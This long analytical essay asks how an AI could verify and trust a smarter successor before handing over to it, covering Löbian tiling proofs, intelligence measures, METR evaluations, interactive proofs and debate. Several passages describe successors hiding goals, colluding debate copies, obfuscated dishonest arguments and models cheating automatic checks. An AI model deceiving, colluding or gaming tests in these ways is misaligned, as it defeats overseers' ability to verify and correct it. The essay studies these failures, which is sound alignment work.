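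- The successor always either follows its own fallback plan or takes an action that its theory, T′, proves to be at least as good.
- The successor's fallback plan is at least as good as the parent's, by the parent's utility function.
- T′ is sound.
- The parent's action will really put this successor in place.

Whatever the successor observes, it will then either follow its fallback plan or take an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. Since T′ is sound, that action really is at least as good. On average, the successor therefore does at least as well as its own fallback plan, and so at least as well as the parent's fallback plan. The parent has approved the successor without predicting any of its actions.

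Soares imposes no condition on how the successor's suggester works. It could be far cleverer than the parent's, and the parent would not need to understand it to trust the successor, because the verifier would block any action without a valid proof. But the parent still has to prove that T′ is sound, and by Löb's theorem it can't do that if T′ is as strong as T. The design also guarantees only that the successor will do no worse than the fallback plan.

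Soares also covers a parent that may fail to install its successor, for example because of a hardware fault. Suppose the parent's fallback plan is worth 50, the successor's plan is worth 60, and installation fails 5% of the time. If a failure is worth 0, the parent can count on an expected value of 0.95 × 60 = 57 from handing over, which is more than 50, so it can hand over. If a failure is worth −200, it can count on only 57 − 10 = 47, which is less than 50, so the proof fails.

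The parent also needs to know a lot about its environment. Soares's example is Botworld, a simulated grid where robots build and program other robots. A robot that knows Botworld's rules can prove what its actions will do, but a parent in the physical world has no complete list of rules.

### Agents that reason with probabilities

Löb's theorem applies to proofs, so a parent that relies on probabilities may be able to avoid it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, without first proving that it is safe. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves.

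Some ways of making decisions don't tile, meaning that an agent using them would want a successor that decides differently. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying would only lose the agent $10. An agent that considers only its present prospects will refuse at that point, so before the toss it would want to replace itself with a successor that pays. Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

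In one version of this theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behavior without it and so does equally well. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has fixed all its actions in advance is not really trusting its later selves, and no realistic agent could plan so completely.

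In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time, but its choices may then conflict. Suppose it must choose twice between a green button and a red one, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other choice will be red with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so it will choose red whenever q is above 2/3. It would then do better by modifying itself to choose green. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. They can then prove a form of Vingean reflection, in which the agent has no reason to modify itself even though it knows only that its later actions will follow the same decision rule.

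The proof needs other strong assumptions, and Demski and colleagues discuss their weaknesses:

- Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot lead to further modifications.
- The agent must be able to reason about its own probability estimates. A framework for doing this consistently exists, but no real computer could run it.
- The agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, although it doesn't know what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

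They expect to weaken the limit on self-modification but not remove it. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The same is true of a parent AI that permanently hands over to its successor.

The theorem also doesn't show why a parent should trust a successor smarter than itself. Its agents already find the action with the highest expected utility by their own estimates, however much computation that takes, so a smarter successor could not improve on their choices. To cover real agents, a theorem would have to allow for computational uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about things an agent could work out from what it knows but hasn't had time to. Demski and colleagues offer conjectures about this, starting from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before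 anyone has proved or refuted them. One difficulty is that such an agent's early beliefs can be almost anything, so the commitments it would have made at the start are a poor guide.

### Alexander's ordinal measure

If each parent gives its successor a weaker theory, the successors lose some mathematical strength with each handover. In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Alexander (2020) similarly argued about agents in general that an idealised parent that knows its child's code, and knows that the child is truthful, must be more intelligent than the child by a certain measure.

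The measure uses ordinals, which continue counting past infinity. The smallest infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and, much later, ω × 2 and ω². An agent names an ordinal by writing a program. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only that program names 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 names 2. In general, if every output of a program names an ordinal, the program names the smallest ordinal greater than all of those ordinals. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever therefore names ω. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it can name.

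Suppose a parent knows its child's code and knows that the child is truthful, meaning that everything the child claims to know is true. The parent can then write a program, P, that prints every ordinal-naming program the child would produce if it listed them forever. Since the child is truthful, everything P prints names an ordinal, so the parent knows that P names an ordinal too. That ordinal is larger than any the child can name, so the parent's level is higher than the child's. For example, if the child could name only the numbers from 0 to 5, P would name 6. If the child could name every finite number and nothing higher, P would name ω.

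One objection is that the child may be too fast or complicated for the parent to simulate. Alexander replies that the parent never has to run the child's code, because it can write P by pasting that code into a larger program. Another objection is that a parent could always print an exact copy of itself, which would be just as intelligent. The parent could do this, but, much like a theory that cannot prove its own soundness, it could not know that the copy was truthful. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, an earlier paper by Alexander with a more formal proof, cites a 1985 result by William Reinhardt that no such agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

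If each child becomes a parent under the same conditions, the levels keep falling, but they can't fall forever because no descending sequence of ordinals is infinite. Even a parent at level ω must have a child at a finite level. If that child is at level one million, at most a million further generations can follow. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin law in biology, under which no line of organisms can reproduce forever with only one parent in each generation. He adds that the descendants may look like improvements for a long time, since they can be faster and better at solving practical problems while their mathematical knowledge shrinks.

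Two parents can avoid this result by working together. Each writes part of the child's code and keeps it secret from the other. Neither parent knows the whole code, so neither can write P, and the child may be more intelligent than both. If the parents trust each other, they can still trust the child, but each has to rely on that trust instead of proof for half of the design. This also may not help if a single parent created both of them. If that grandparent could work out the grandchild's code and truthfulness, its level would have to be higher than the grandchild's.

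Alexander's earlier paper goes too far when it presents the result as a reason to doubt that real machines will go on designing ever more intelligent machines. His agents know every logical consequence of what they know and have unlimited time to list those consequences. The measure covers only one kind of mathematical knowledge, and Alexander accepts that an agent could be good at solving problems and poor at naming ordinals. A real child would also learn from the world after its creation. He replies that the child will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, and that someone could tell the parent what they were, but the parent would then no longer be deciding in advance.

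The most important requirement is that the parent know the child is truthful. A parent that is only 99% confident doesn't meet it, so the theorem doesn't limit how intelligent that parent's child can be. The theorem shows that if a child is above its parent on this measure, the parent cannot know both the child's code and that the child is truthful. The parent could still build such a child without that certainty. Truthfulness is also separate from goals, so a child that never makes a mathematical mistake could still have the goal of turning the parent's hardware into paperclips.

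### What proof could deliver

In favourable conditions, a proof could still give the parent enough reason to approve its successor. Suppose the parent has proved that the successor will pursue the same utility function, and is 98% confident that its axioms describe the successor and the hardware correctly. The probability that the successor shares the parent's goals is then at least 0.98, well above the 0.55 threshold in the earlier example where a bad successor would do serious harm. Soares's design shows that the parent could reach this confidence about a successor much better than itself at finding plans, if it accepted some loss of logical strength.

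To approve a successor by proof, the parent needs code it can understand. A modern AI's program can be fairly short, but most of its behaviour depends on its parameters. A parent could prove how many operations such a system performs for each answer without knowing what goals the system has. Soares's design partly avoids this problem because the parent has to understand the verifier but not the suggester. But the suggester must then supply a formal proof for every action it proposes, and few real decisions come with one. Interactive proofs, which let a weaker agent check a stronger one's claims by questioning it, don't require readable code, but they establish particular claims rather than what the successor's goals are.

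The parent also needs a formal statement of its own goals, since the theorem it has to prove contains its utility function. Even a paperclip AI would need a definition of a paperclip that its axioms connect to the physical world. An AI that acquired its goals through training may not know exactly what they are, as in Salib's example of the metal-bending AI. If it writes down the wrong goal, it can prove that its successor will pursue that goal perfectly and still lose what it cares about. A parent that could write down its goals correctly and prove that a smarter agent would pursue them would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

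## Measuring whether the successor is smarter without looking inside it

A parent AI will rarely have a proof about its successor, but it can still set the successor problems and compare the results with its own. This requires no access to the successor's code, so it should work even if the two AIs have completely different designs. The view that a parent need only establish that its successor is the better mind depends on comparisons like these. But the parent can't learn a capable successor's goals from a test of ability, and it isn't obvious that the parent can measure even ability.

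A successor is cognitively superior if it does better than its parent across a wide range of problems. Superiority is easy to recognise when only chess matters and one program always beats the other. It is harder to recognise when two minds are good at different things, because someone has to choose the problems and decide how much each one counts.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a definition that applies to any system, including people, flies and chatbots. They define intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they ignore how the agent works inside. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is

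Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The terms are:

- An environment, μ, takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Chess against a particular opponent is an environment, with a reward for winning.
- E contains every environment that a computer can simulate, including those with random events, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1.
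- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on average.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the total. It halves with each extra bit.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents that prefer the simplest explanation of what they have seen. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions led to rewards would score higher, because it can learn something in almost any environment.

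The weighting makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on simple environments. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Doing 0.001 better in the first raises an agent's score more than doing 0.9 better in the second. Alexander, who later proposed the ordinal measure, points out in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. A successor that surpassed its parent only at complicated work, such as scientific research, would have almost the same score as the parent.

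Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program for each environment. Finding it would require knowing what every shorter program does, including those that run forever, and no general method can identify those. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by generating programs at random and testing the agent in the environments they describe.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter measure K on a chosen reference machine, a computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than the length of a translator between the two, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

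Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. In one of their examples, 99.9% of the total weight goes to an environment where the agent's first action brings either the maximum reward forever or none. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and one that doesn't scores below 0.001, however well it does in other environments. They also show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine ranks it almost at the top. They call such machines unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. If a parent used its own design as the reference machine, it would give the most weight to environments that it finds easy to describe, which could favour minds like its own.

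Leike and Hutter prove that no successor can do at least as well as its parent in every environment and better in some. If two agents would ever act differently, some environment rewards what the first would do and punishes what the second would do. The parent therefore can't avoid weighting environments, and has to decide which ones matter. It is in a better position to do this than someone developing a general theory of intelligence, because it has particular goals and some idea of the problems it will face in pursuing them.

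### Problems that are easy to check

Some of those problems will be too hard for the parent to solve, which makes the successor's answers hard to mark. One way around this is to use problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Factoring is the standard example. It takes some trial and error to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but only one multiplication to check it. For numbers many hundreds of digits long, no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time, but checking them still takes a fraction of a second.

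The parent could multiply two large primes, erase its record of them, and ask the successor to recover them from the product. The successor is very unlikely to guess them, so a single correct answer is strong evidence that it can do something the parent can't, whatever its design. But it may just have a clever factoring method or hardware built for factoring, and be poor at everything else. A failure is also ambiguous, since the successor may not have tried.

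Mathematical proofs test a wider range of abilities. If the successor writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a simple program can check every line. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196* (2026), reported that Anthropic's AI Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, too long for a person to check by reading, and Anthropic had since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the report is right, it shows what Claude and a mathematician can do together. A parent would need to know what the successor had done by itself, and that the formal statement matched the conjecture it cared about.

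### Forecasts and unseen tasks

Forecasts can cover almost any subject, and events eventually settle who was right. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true probability is q, the forecaster's expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by giving its honest estimate.

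Suppose a parent gives a probability of 0.5 to events that really have a probability of 0.7, while its successor gives 0.7. The parent's expected score is 0.25 and the successor's is 0.21. This difference is small compared with the effect of luck, since the successor will score either 0.09 or 0.49 on any one question. The parent would need well over a hundred independent questions to detect the difference reliably. Questions about next week's events would give results quickly, but a handover may depend on skill at predicting events many years away. A successor with enough influence might also make its own forecasts come true.

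A successor can do well on a familiar test because it saw the answers in training. Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, a post on MIT's Poggio Lab website, notes that the solutions to well-known tests end up in the training data of later models. To prevent this, the parent could invent thousands of small games and measure how quickly each AI learns them. Legg and Hutter observe that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

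If rewards are the successor's only guide, a low score may mean that it never worked out what the task was. Puzzles with one official answer are even riskier as tests, because a mind with a different design might find that 58, rather than 10, is the simpler way to continue 2, 4, 6, 8.

### Direct contests

In a contest the parent doesn't have to know the best move or understand its opponent's reasons, because the rules determine who won. Chess players compare results using Elo ratings. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

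E_A = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If A is rated 400 points higher, the exponent is −1, and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. An expected score of 0.60 corresponds to a gap of only about 70 points.

The parent needs more games to detect a smaller gap. Suppose there are no draws and the parent wants to distinguish a successor that wins 60% of games from one that is its equal. In 160 games, an equal successor would win 91 or more about 5% of the time, while a 60% winner would do so about 81% of the time. Detecting a 51% winner with similar reliability would take about 15,000 games. At a gap of 400 points, ten games would be enough, because an equal successor would win eight or more about 5% of the time and the stronger one about 95% of the time.

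The parent can also learn from moves that surprise it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes a player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer can predict either player's next move equally well. But when Deep Blue makes an unlikely move, its opponent should expect to do worse than before, because Deep Blue has probably seen something the opponent missed, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue should make its opponent expect to win sooner. If a parent keeps losing to moves it considers weak, its opponent probably understands the game better.

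An Elo rating describes results at one game against one group of opponents. It can't represent a circle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. A successor that beats its parent may have found just one flaw in the parent's play, and might lose to opponents the parent beats easily. The parent can reduce this risk by using many games and many opponents, but it then has to decide again how much weight to give each one.

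### The distinguishability experiment

Mitropolsky proposes a contest in which the AIs choose the questions themselves. An AI of type B, the distinguisher, talks with a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or an AI of type A pretending to be B. The distinguisher then guesses which it was. If it guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin, then A ranks at least as high as B. The idea is that, as far as B can tell, A can do everything B can.

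The experiment then runs the other way, with A as the distinguisher and B pretending to be A. Suppose the successor is A, the parent is B, and ε is 0.05. If the parent is right 51% of the time and the successor is right 95% of the time, the successor ranks strictly higher. It can pass for the parent, but the parent can't pass for it. There are four possible results:

| | A can't tell B from another A | A can tell B from another A |
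|---|---|---|
| B can't tell A from another B | A and B rank equally | A ranks higher |
| B can tell A from another B | B ranks higher | Neither ranks at least as high as the other |

This asymmetry could rank two minds with no common design, without anyone choosing a reference machine or a set of tasks. The ranking is reliable only if the distinguishers are good at distinguishing. A distinguisher that guesses at random is right half the time, so every AI would rank at least as high as that distinguisher, even one that can barely hold a conversation. A parent that excels at mathematics but never asks about it could be fooled by a successor that can't do mathematics. A conversation also can't test abilities that take months to show.

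The experiment can also rank a smarter successor too low. Copies of the parent might all name the same word when asked for a random one, because they share weights. The parent could then recognise its copies by asking for a word, and the successor couldn't work out the answer however intelligent it was. Mitropolsky considers letting the imitator question a separate copy of the distinguisher first, which would help. If both AIs have such habits, each will catch the other, which is the bottom right cell of the table. Mitropolsky's definition doesn't guarantee that any two agents are comparable, although he writes that they are.

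A ranking of successors should also be transitive, so that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Mitropolsky proves this only for a special class of agents. When these agents test a partner, they sometimes ask it to imitate a third agent, and they can consult a fresh copy of themselves. Their own imitations don't depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Suppose A is posing as B, and B asks it to imitate C. A's imitation of C must look to B just like B's own, or B would catch A. If C could tell the two imitations apart, B could too, by asking a fresh copy of itself to play C and judge them. So C can't tell A's imitation from B's, and it already can't tell B's from the real C. Mitropolsky says that some steps are informal, including the assumption that the agents will ask the obvious questions.

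In March 2026 his group was running the experiment on leading AI models but had no results to report. If a successor passes, the parent has another reason for caution, because an AI that can answer any question the parent thinks to ask just as the parent would can also give the parent's answers to questions about its own goals.

### Whether the judge must resemble the successor

Two preprints argue that a judge can't evaluate a very different mind efficiently. *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) treats knowledge as general when a learner succeeds evenly across the whole range of situations it can perceive. A judge could measure this by sampling those situations and the learner's responses from scratch, but that would be slow. The preprint argues that a shorter test works only if the judge and learner have a close "cognitive association".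 Otherwise, the judge can't tell both accurately and efficiently whether the learner is more, less or equally intelligent.

According to *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a judge gradually becomes less accurate and less confident as it and the mind it is judging diverge in what they perceive and how they interpret it. Eventually the judge can no longer reconstruct the other mind's general intelligence at all. The preprint also gives only a partial order, so some pairs of agents have no ranking.

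The idea is plausible. A teacher who sees a child add ten pairs of numbers correctly can assume that the child will manage an eleventh, because the teacher knows how children learn addition. The same ten answers from an unfamiliar mind may not justify that assumption. But both preprints derive their conclusions from a particular definition of intelligence, and neither had been peer reviewed when it appeared. The conclusion also applies only to efficient tests, and a parent AI about to hand over everything might accept a slow one. It can also check a factorisation without resembling its successor at all.

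In a contrary example from Arbital, people who found a giant alien machine might be able to tell that its builders were extraordinarily intelligent without knowing what the machine was for. Hard metal pipes would suggest a stable solution to some problem, and superconducting cables an efficient way of carrying electricity. People could recognise these signs because they and the aliens are subject to the same physics, even if their minds differ.

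These positions are compatible because recognising great skill in one field takes less knowledge than comparing two minds across every field. Recognition has limits, since an engineer in 1800 would not have understood why anyone would cool a cable to a very low temperature. Observers are also only recognising skill at finding means to a goal. Arbital notes that one may be surer of a smarter agent's strategies than of its goals, which is a problem for a parent AI that cares most about its successor's goals.

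### Strange intelligence

These tests could all give clear results without either system being smarter overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no single scale of intelligence, because there are many kinds of goals and environments and no correct way to list and weight them. One reasonable model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally reasonable one might give a very different result.

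Some researchers call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to have "strange" intelligence, with superhuman abilities in some areas, subhuman ones in others, and surprising mistakes even where it excels. One absurd mistake therefore doesn't show that an AI lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people do. A high IQ score also doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that people with high scores tend to have.

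How strong the argument is depends on how closely different abilities are correlated. Legg and Hutter report that standard human intelligence tests, used correctly, all measure approximately the same thing. If AI abilities were correlated in the same way, a single number would lose little information. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the loss depends on weak correlations, and there is some evidence that current systems' abilities are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's AI agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

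Unevenness matters most when a job needs several abilities. Suppose a project has ten different steps, all of which must succeed, and the parent has a 90% chance at each. It will complete the project about 35% of the time. A successor with a 99% chance at nine of the steps and a 30% chance at the tenth has a higher average, but it will complete the project only about 27% of the time. If the parent keeps running instead of being replaced, it can do the tenth step itself and leave the other nine to the successor, which raises the success rate to about 82%.

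### The ceiling on present tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has faced many of the same problems. Its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by giving the model tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to the model's success rates.

The method works well only if the model fails some of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with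 the tasks it had at the time.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AIs. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AIs as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

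Cheating can also distort the results. If a model passes a task's automatic check without doing the work, its score will be too high. A parent that looked only at final scores could then overestimate its successor's ability and miss evidence about its goals.

In November 2026, METR raised the ceiling with a new set that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Timing people becomes less practical as tasks get longer, so testers rely more on estimates of how long the tasks would take. A parent that measured tasks by its own working time would have the same difficulty.

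A test with a ceiling can still show that a successor is better than its parent, because a successor that solves every task the parent can't is clearly ahead on those tasks. But the replacement threshold depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose keeping the parent is worth 10 and a successor with other goals would be worth nothing. If the tests show only that a successor with the parent's goals would be worth at least 20, the parent needs a probability of 10/20, or 0.50, that the successor shares its goals to be sure of meeting the threshold. If better tests showed that such a successor would be worth 100, a probability of 0.10 would be enough.

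Critics also question whether the tasks represent real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways that METR acknowledges its earlier tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's measurements suggest.

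METR's November update includes some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A parent's decision depends on designing evaluations to test its successor, and a parent with abilities like these models' would be weak at that. It would also have to score work that has no answer key and no winner. If it can't see why the successor's answer is better than its own, it could ask the successor to explain.

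## Checking a smarter successor's claims by questioning it

A successor's explanation is useful to the parent only if the parent can tell whether it is true, and a successor that reasons better than the parent may also be better at making a false explanation convincing. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since 1985, when Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random, so the prover can't prepare its answers in advance.

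Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives an example that uses networks of points joined by lines. Suppose a successor claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The parent may have no practical way to check this itself. But it can pick one of the networks at random, shuffle the labels, and ask the successor which one it picked. If the networks are different, a capable successor can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both and the successor can only guess. A successor with a false claim would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row.

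An interactive proof must have two properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with some small probability.

Soundness covers every possible prover, so the parent doesn't need to know how the successor works or share its architecture. The method also applies to far more than problems like factoring, where the parent can check an answer without further questions. Under a theorem known as IP = PSPACE, the problems that have interactive proofs with a reasonably fast verifier are exactly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" here means that the verifier's time and the computer's memory grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) One such problem is working out which player would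 win the board game Hex from a given position, on a board of any size.

### The sum-check protocol

The proof of this theorem relies on a method for checking long sums. Suppose the successor claims that if you add up g(x, y) = x + 2xy for every combination of x and y in {0, 1}, the total is 4. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts. The parent checks the claim as follows:

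1. The successor sends the expression 4X, which it says is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The parent tries X = 0 and X = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the claimed total.
2. The parent draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 5. Since 4 × 5 = 20, the successor now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 20.
3. The successor sends 5 + 10Y, which it says is g(5, Y). The parent tries Y = 0 and Y = 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, which matches.
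4. The parent draws another random number and gets 7, so the expression gives 5 + 70 = 75. It then calculates g(5, 7) = 5 + 2 × 5 × 7 = 75 for itself and accepts the claim.

Suppose the successor claims that the total is 5. It can't send 4X, because that would fail the first check, so it has to send a different expression, such as 5X. Both are straight lines, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. The parent therefore has at most a 1 in 101 chance of drawing the number where the false line gives the true value. Otherwise the successor has to defend another false claim in the second round, where it again has at most a 1 in 101 chance of escaping. The false claim survives both rounds with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%. If the parent runs the whole process four times with new random numbers, the chance that the claim survives every time is less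 than one in six million.

The parent's draws have to be unpredictable. If the successor knew the parent would draw 5, it could send 60X + 23, which gives the false total of 5 (modulo 101) in the first check and has the true value, 20, at X = 5. It could then answer the remaining questions honestly, and the parent would accept the false total.

The parent could have added the four terms itself in this two-variable example. With 100 variables, the sum would have more than 10^30 terms, but the parent would still have to check only 100 short expressions and calculate g once. It would need a modulus much larger than 101, because each round adds another chance of error. Finding the true expressions may also be too much work for the successor, even if it is very capable. Researchers have therefore developed "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover does a feasible amount of work and the verifier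 does much less.

### The Turing test as an interactive proof

Shieber uses interactive proofs as an analogy for the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it in text. He is answering an objection by the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour's conversation. The machine could pass an hour-long test just by looking up its replies, and looking up replies doesn't seem intelligent.

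In his reply, Shieber supposes that a judge picks k conversations at random and the machine responds sensibly in more than 75% of them. If the machine could respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be below e^(−k/16), or about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. To store a table covering every possible conversation, the machine would need space that grows exponentially with the conversations' length. Shieber estimates that the universe can hold no more than 10^200 bits, which is too few for a table of every conversation of about 140 words, a length a person can speak in under a minute.

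A machine that keeps passing has therefore almost certainly not memorised its answers, and has a general ability to hold a sensible conversation. Shieber says that this defeats Block's objection but does not prove that the machine is intelligent, because another objection might succeed. Passing also does not show that the machine is conscious or what it wants, since a strategic successor would converse as well as an honest one. Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. A successor that would betray its parent in one situation out of a million has a 99.9% chance of behaving well in all of 1,000 random tests.

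Shieber also points out that an interactive proof convinces only the verifier that takes part. Anyone who knows the questions in advance can produce a perfect transcript, so the parent should ask the successor its own questions instead of reading a transcript of someone else's. A prover can also cheat by taking part in two proofs at once. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at the same time by sending each judge's messages to the other. A successor connected to another AI could pass off that AI's answers as its own.

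### Claims that depend on judgement

The parent has no formula for many of the claims it wants to check. Suppose the successor has written a long contract and claims that the parent would approve of every clause. The parent can read any one clause and decide whether it approves, but it can't write down the function it uses to decide. Computer scientists call a function like this, which can be queried but not inspected, an oracle.

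Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not carry over to calculations that consult an oracle. In the sum-check example, the parent had to calculate g(5, 7), although x and y were only ever 0 or 1 in the original sum. This was possible because g is a formula, which can be evaluated at 5 and 7, but a yes-or-no judgement about a clause has no value there.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every calculation of this kind. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. They avoid this problem by requiring the calculation to be "robust", meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change. If up to 5% of the answers could change without affecting the result, the parent can check a small sample whose size doesn't depend on how many answers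 there are. This could suit a question like "would the parent approve of most of these clauses?" but not a contract in which one bad clause would be disastrous. The most efficient versions of their method also assume that the prover can't break certain kinds of cryptography, which a parent may not want to assume about a much smarter successor.

### Debate between two successors

Another way to handle judgement is to add a second prover. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They proved that ideal debaters can help the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, even when the calculation uses an oracle.

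*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge may have to read very little to check a long calculation. One debater, Alice, writes out every step. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with about a million steps, each combining two bits into one, the judge has to read 20 bits to find out which step Bob means and 3 more to check it. Bob can win by pointing to a mistake if Alice has made one, but not otherwise.

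Debate works only if the opposing debater can find the mistake in a false argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei recognise that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues add that the debaters must have equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other. A parent AI could get equal debaters by running two copies of its successor. But if both copies have the same hidden goal and expect the handover to serve it, neither has a reason to expose the other. The parent could reward whichever copy wins, but the copies might care more about the handover than about the reward.

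### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

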